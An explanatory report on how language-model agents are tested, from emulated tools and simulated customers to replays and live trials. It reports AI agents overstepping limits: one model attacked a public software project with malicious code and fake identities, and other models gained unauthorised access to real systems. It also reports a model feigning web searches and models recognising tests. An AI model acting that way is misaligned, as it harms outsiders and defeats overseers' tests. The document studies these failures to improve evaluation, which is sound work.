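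The team should therefore set a maximum number of tests before the first run, as *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) does for comparisons between robot policies. If the team reaches the maximum without crossing either bound, the result is "undecided". The team can then run more tests under a new plan, improve the system to widen the margin, or restrict the operating conditions to those where the evidence is already sufficient.

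## Emulated tools, simulated users and live trials for language-model systems

A language-model agent reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment service, reads their output and decides what to do next. The real agent can run in any test, so testers rarely need a simplified version of it. They simplify its surroundings instead, including the tools, the users and the computers it can reach.

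The table shows the options for an invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

| Type of test | What surrounds the real model | Failures that are hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | A written question and a marking scheme | Mistakes that build up over many steps |
| Imitated tools | A second language model that writes the tools' replies | Errors that depend on quirks of the real payment software |
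| Simulated users | A second language model that plays the customer | Misunderstandings with real customers |
| Sandbox | Real software on an isolated computer | Harm to outside people and services |
| Replay | Recorded requests from real customers | Trouble that starts after the customer reacts to a new reply |
| Live trial | Real customers and real services | Rare failures, unless the trial is long |

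As with driving software that runs slowly, a simplified test environment saves little computing time if the same large model has to run in every test. It instead saves the work of building a copy of the payment service, recruiting customers and repairing damage.

### Tools imitated by a language model

ToolEmu, a test framework from 2023, used a language model to stand in for an agent's tools. In the refund example, the method works like this:

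1. The agent sends a command, such as "refund €40 on order 5512".
2. The emulator, a second language model with a description of the tool and a log of earlier commands, writes a plausible reply.
3. The agent reads the reply and chooses its next action.
4. Another language model reads the finished log and looks for harmful actions.

Testers can therefore try an agent with tools that have no test version. But the emulator can get the tool's behaviour wrong. If it approves a refund larger than the order, which the real service would reject, the test may raise a false alarm. If it never imitates a timeout, the test will miss an agent that pays twice when the first payment seems to fail.

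An emulator becomes more realistic when it has more information about the real tools. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied this with about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by staff at OpenAI. They gave the emulator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the emulator can run commands
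- a database of earlier commands and replies
- read-only access to network services.

A judge, also a language model, was then given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the emulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers had tuned the emulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still detect a difference. For safety testing, it is more useful to check whether the agent misbehaves as often as it did in real use. When the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own recorded sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. However, an emulator with all four aids is no longer a lightweight substitute, because it needs detailed records and a working copy of the code.

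### Simulated users compared with real people

Two studies from 2026 replaced simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In each task, the customer requests, for example, an exchange or a new flight, the agent uses tools to arrange it, and a program checks the result against the correct one.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first varied only the model that played the customer. Across 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another. A team that changed its simulator between releases could mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

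They ran each task five times with a simulated customer to sort the tasks into six levels of difficulty. They then chose three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and recruited people to play the customer.

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Three hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Three at the 60% level | 60% | 39.0% |
| All 18 | 50% | 45.2% |

The overall rates differed by only five percentage points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The average gap within a difficulty level was 15.1 points.

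Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and its measured success rate would probably rise on a rerun with any customer. This effect doesn't easily explain the drop at the 60% level, because the average for all 115 tasks was about 68% and chance alone would more likely have raised the rate there.

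The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real results differed by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would not see that its agent served the second group worse.

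The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 retail and airline tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all the necessary details at the start, showed little real uncertainty and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulators also rated the service too generously.

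A simulator that talks more like a person does not necessarily give a more accurate success rate:

| Who played the customer | Similarity to people's communication style (100 = identical) | Average gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 8.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 11.7 points |
| HumanLike-7B, trained to sound human | 35.7 | 22.0 points |

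GPT-4o's style was among the least human, but its success rates were almost as close to people's as those of a second group of people. Teams that want to estimate success rates should therefore compare them directly, because a natural-sounding conversation is weak evidence that they match.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports more favourable results for simulated users. Reviewers judged 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong, and the main score varied with a standard deviation of 2.2 points when the simulator's model was changed. But the reviewers judged replies one at a time and did not measure whether the agent would succeed as often with people. Each reply can be plausible even if the simulated customer is unusually patient and well organised overall.

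Both τ-bench studies held the agent fixed during the comparison with people, so they don't show whether simulated users rank agents correctly. They may not for some pairs of agents. Suppose agent A asks for missing details and agent B guesses them. The two do equally well with a simulated customer who supplies everything at the start, but B makes more mistakes with real customers, who often leave something out. The simulator's error doesn't cancel when the agents are compared, because it overstates B's performance relative to A's.

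A team can run the agents it wants to compare on a random sample of tasks, using both kinds of customer for each task. If the two sets of results correlate across tasks, control variates can combine them into one estimate.

### Written biology tests and a laboratory trial

Some evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help. Written tests are cheap to run, and by 2025 leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. These results raised concern that the models could help beginners acquire dangerous laboratory skills.

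Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that concern in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks without human guidance. The main measure was the share of participants who completed a core set of three tasks.

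Only 4 of 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but with nine completions in total, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Success rates were higher with the models in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant when the researchers counted every participant. People with the models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps in the procedures. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

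A written test gives the model a well-formed question and requires only an answer, whereas beginners in the laboratory trial had to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the work by hand. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers for one of the tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Despite their high written scores, the models did not greatly increase the amount of work participants completed, though the trial does not rule out a smaller benefit.

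The trial would also take almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if all 153 attended 39 four-hour sessions each. The researchers published the results in February 2026, six months after the sessions ended, and the findings apply to models from mid-2025. Developers can run written tests on every new model, but they can't work out from one trial how a higher written score would change the laboratory result.

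### Models that recognise a test

A driving system may behave differently in a simulator because the images look different to its detector. A language model may also behave differently in a simulated setting because it infers from the text that it is in a test. The test can then miss a failure if the model behaves well because it expects to be assessed, or raise a false alarm if the model takes a harmful action because it concludes that nothing around it is real.

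Researchers measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it a record of a conversation or task and asking whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. On a score equivalent to the *C* index, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. A newer model may therefore recognise a test that looked realistic to an older one.

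The same method can measure how realistic a test looks. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to make most of the tests easy to identify.

A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted. In traditional alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developers' intentions, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal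 activity to partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult even in a sandbox. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that, despite initial countermeasures, an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

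### A live test that reached outsiders

Testing in a live environment removes many of these signs but puts other people at risk. An agent with open internet access can contact anyone, so testers can't keep the public away as they could with a fence around a test track.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs.

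In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

The test used the real internet but did not reproduce normal use. The testers switched off the filters that developers usually use to block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, though it had one. These conditions suit a test of maximum ability, but the share of runs with unsanctioned actions does not estimate how often the released product would take such actions. The runs were also not all independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later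 agents found and used.

A test can also become live by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Testers should therefore block outside connections technically, rather than rely on instructions to the model, and check the block before each campaign.

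UK AISI has since begun to add finer network controls, monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. These controls also make the tests somewhat less realistic. If an agent can reach only approved download sites, the test can't show what the agent would do to a stranger's project unless the testers build an imitation of that project.

### Replaying the incident in simulation

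UK AISI did this to investigate the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed it with imitated tools that had no internet access:

1. They took the record of the run up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary. Agents on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.
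3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would break the rules and harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

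Asking the model directly takes the fewest resources of the tests compared, but it would have missed this failure. A developer who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have received the right answer, even though the model went on to attack.

The replay let the researchers change one fact at a time, which they could not have done safely on the live internet. But because the replay began when the model was already about to attack, it measures how often the model continues an attack and provides little evidence of how often the model would start one.

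To find out how common the behaviour was, the researchers also ran 100 simulated scenarios, each starting from a summary of failed attempts at a hacking task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often its reasoning included a statement that the tools' replies were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that replies were fabricated |
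|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because the model might act differently if it took the replies to be real. The researchers left the model out of the replay for the same reason.

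The low rates for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret for a different reason. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer models considered this much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising this kind of test.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even if the model describes its situation as simulated. The original incident supports this, because Mythos 5 also described its real targets as simulated, often for reasons that did not support that conclusion. A model that attacks whenever it classifies its surroundings as fake is dangerous if it misclassifies real ones. A pass by a model that recognises the test is harder to use as evidence, because the result doesn't show how the model would act if it took the situation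 to be real.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Developers with a product in use can build tests from real requests. Williams and colleagues took recorded ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across several releases, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with those measured after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in total.

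When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories that could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to improve on.

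The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The requests then matched those in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay software and its imitation of tools. That difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

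Replayed conversations also looked much less like tests. On all three measures of test recognition, GPT-5.2's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This was a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had originally taken part in. *EvalDetectBench* found that how test-like a conversation looks depends partly on which model wrote the earlier replies, and that regenerating the last few messages does not remove the effect. An outside evaluator who uses one company's model to continue conversations from another company's model may therefore get a less realistic test.

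Different kinds of replay keep different parts of the original situation.

| Type of replay | Preserves | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| New reply to a recorded conversation | The user's real request and its context | The user's reaction and everything after it |
| Recorded tool results | The exact results that the first model received | Results for commands that the first model never gave |
| Imitated tools | The freedom to give new commands | Certainty that the real tool would reply that way |
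| Rerun on live systems | Real replies to new commands | The original state of the systems, and safety for outsiders |

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the second and fourth types. Recorded results suit narrow questions, such as whether a new model draws the same conclusion from the same evidence. They are less useful for finding new dangerous actions, because the recordings contain no results for those actions.

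Replay also can't include requests that users have not yet made. If a new version of the refund agent can cancel subscriptions, recordings from the old version will contain few requests that test this. Replay can miss rare failures too. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Outside researchers usually have no access to recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still small enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

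The last step before full use is often a staged release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version, monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours and going back to the old version if results get worse. If the shop has 20,000 conversations a day, 5% of them over two days is 2,000. A failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in that sample, but one that happens once in 100,000 has a 2% chance. Any failure affects real customers, so a staged release is better suited to mistakes the shop can reverse, such as a wrong refund, than to ones it can't, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger.
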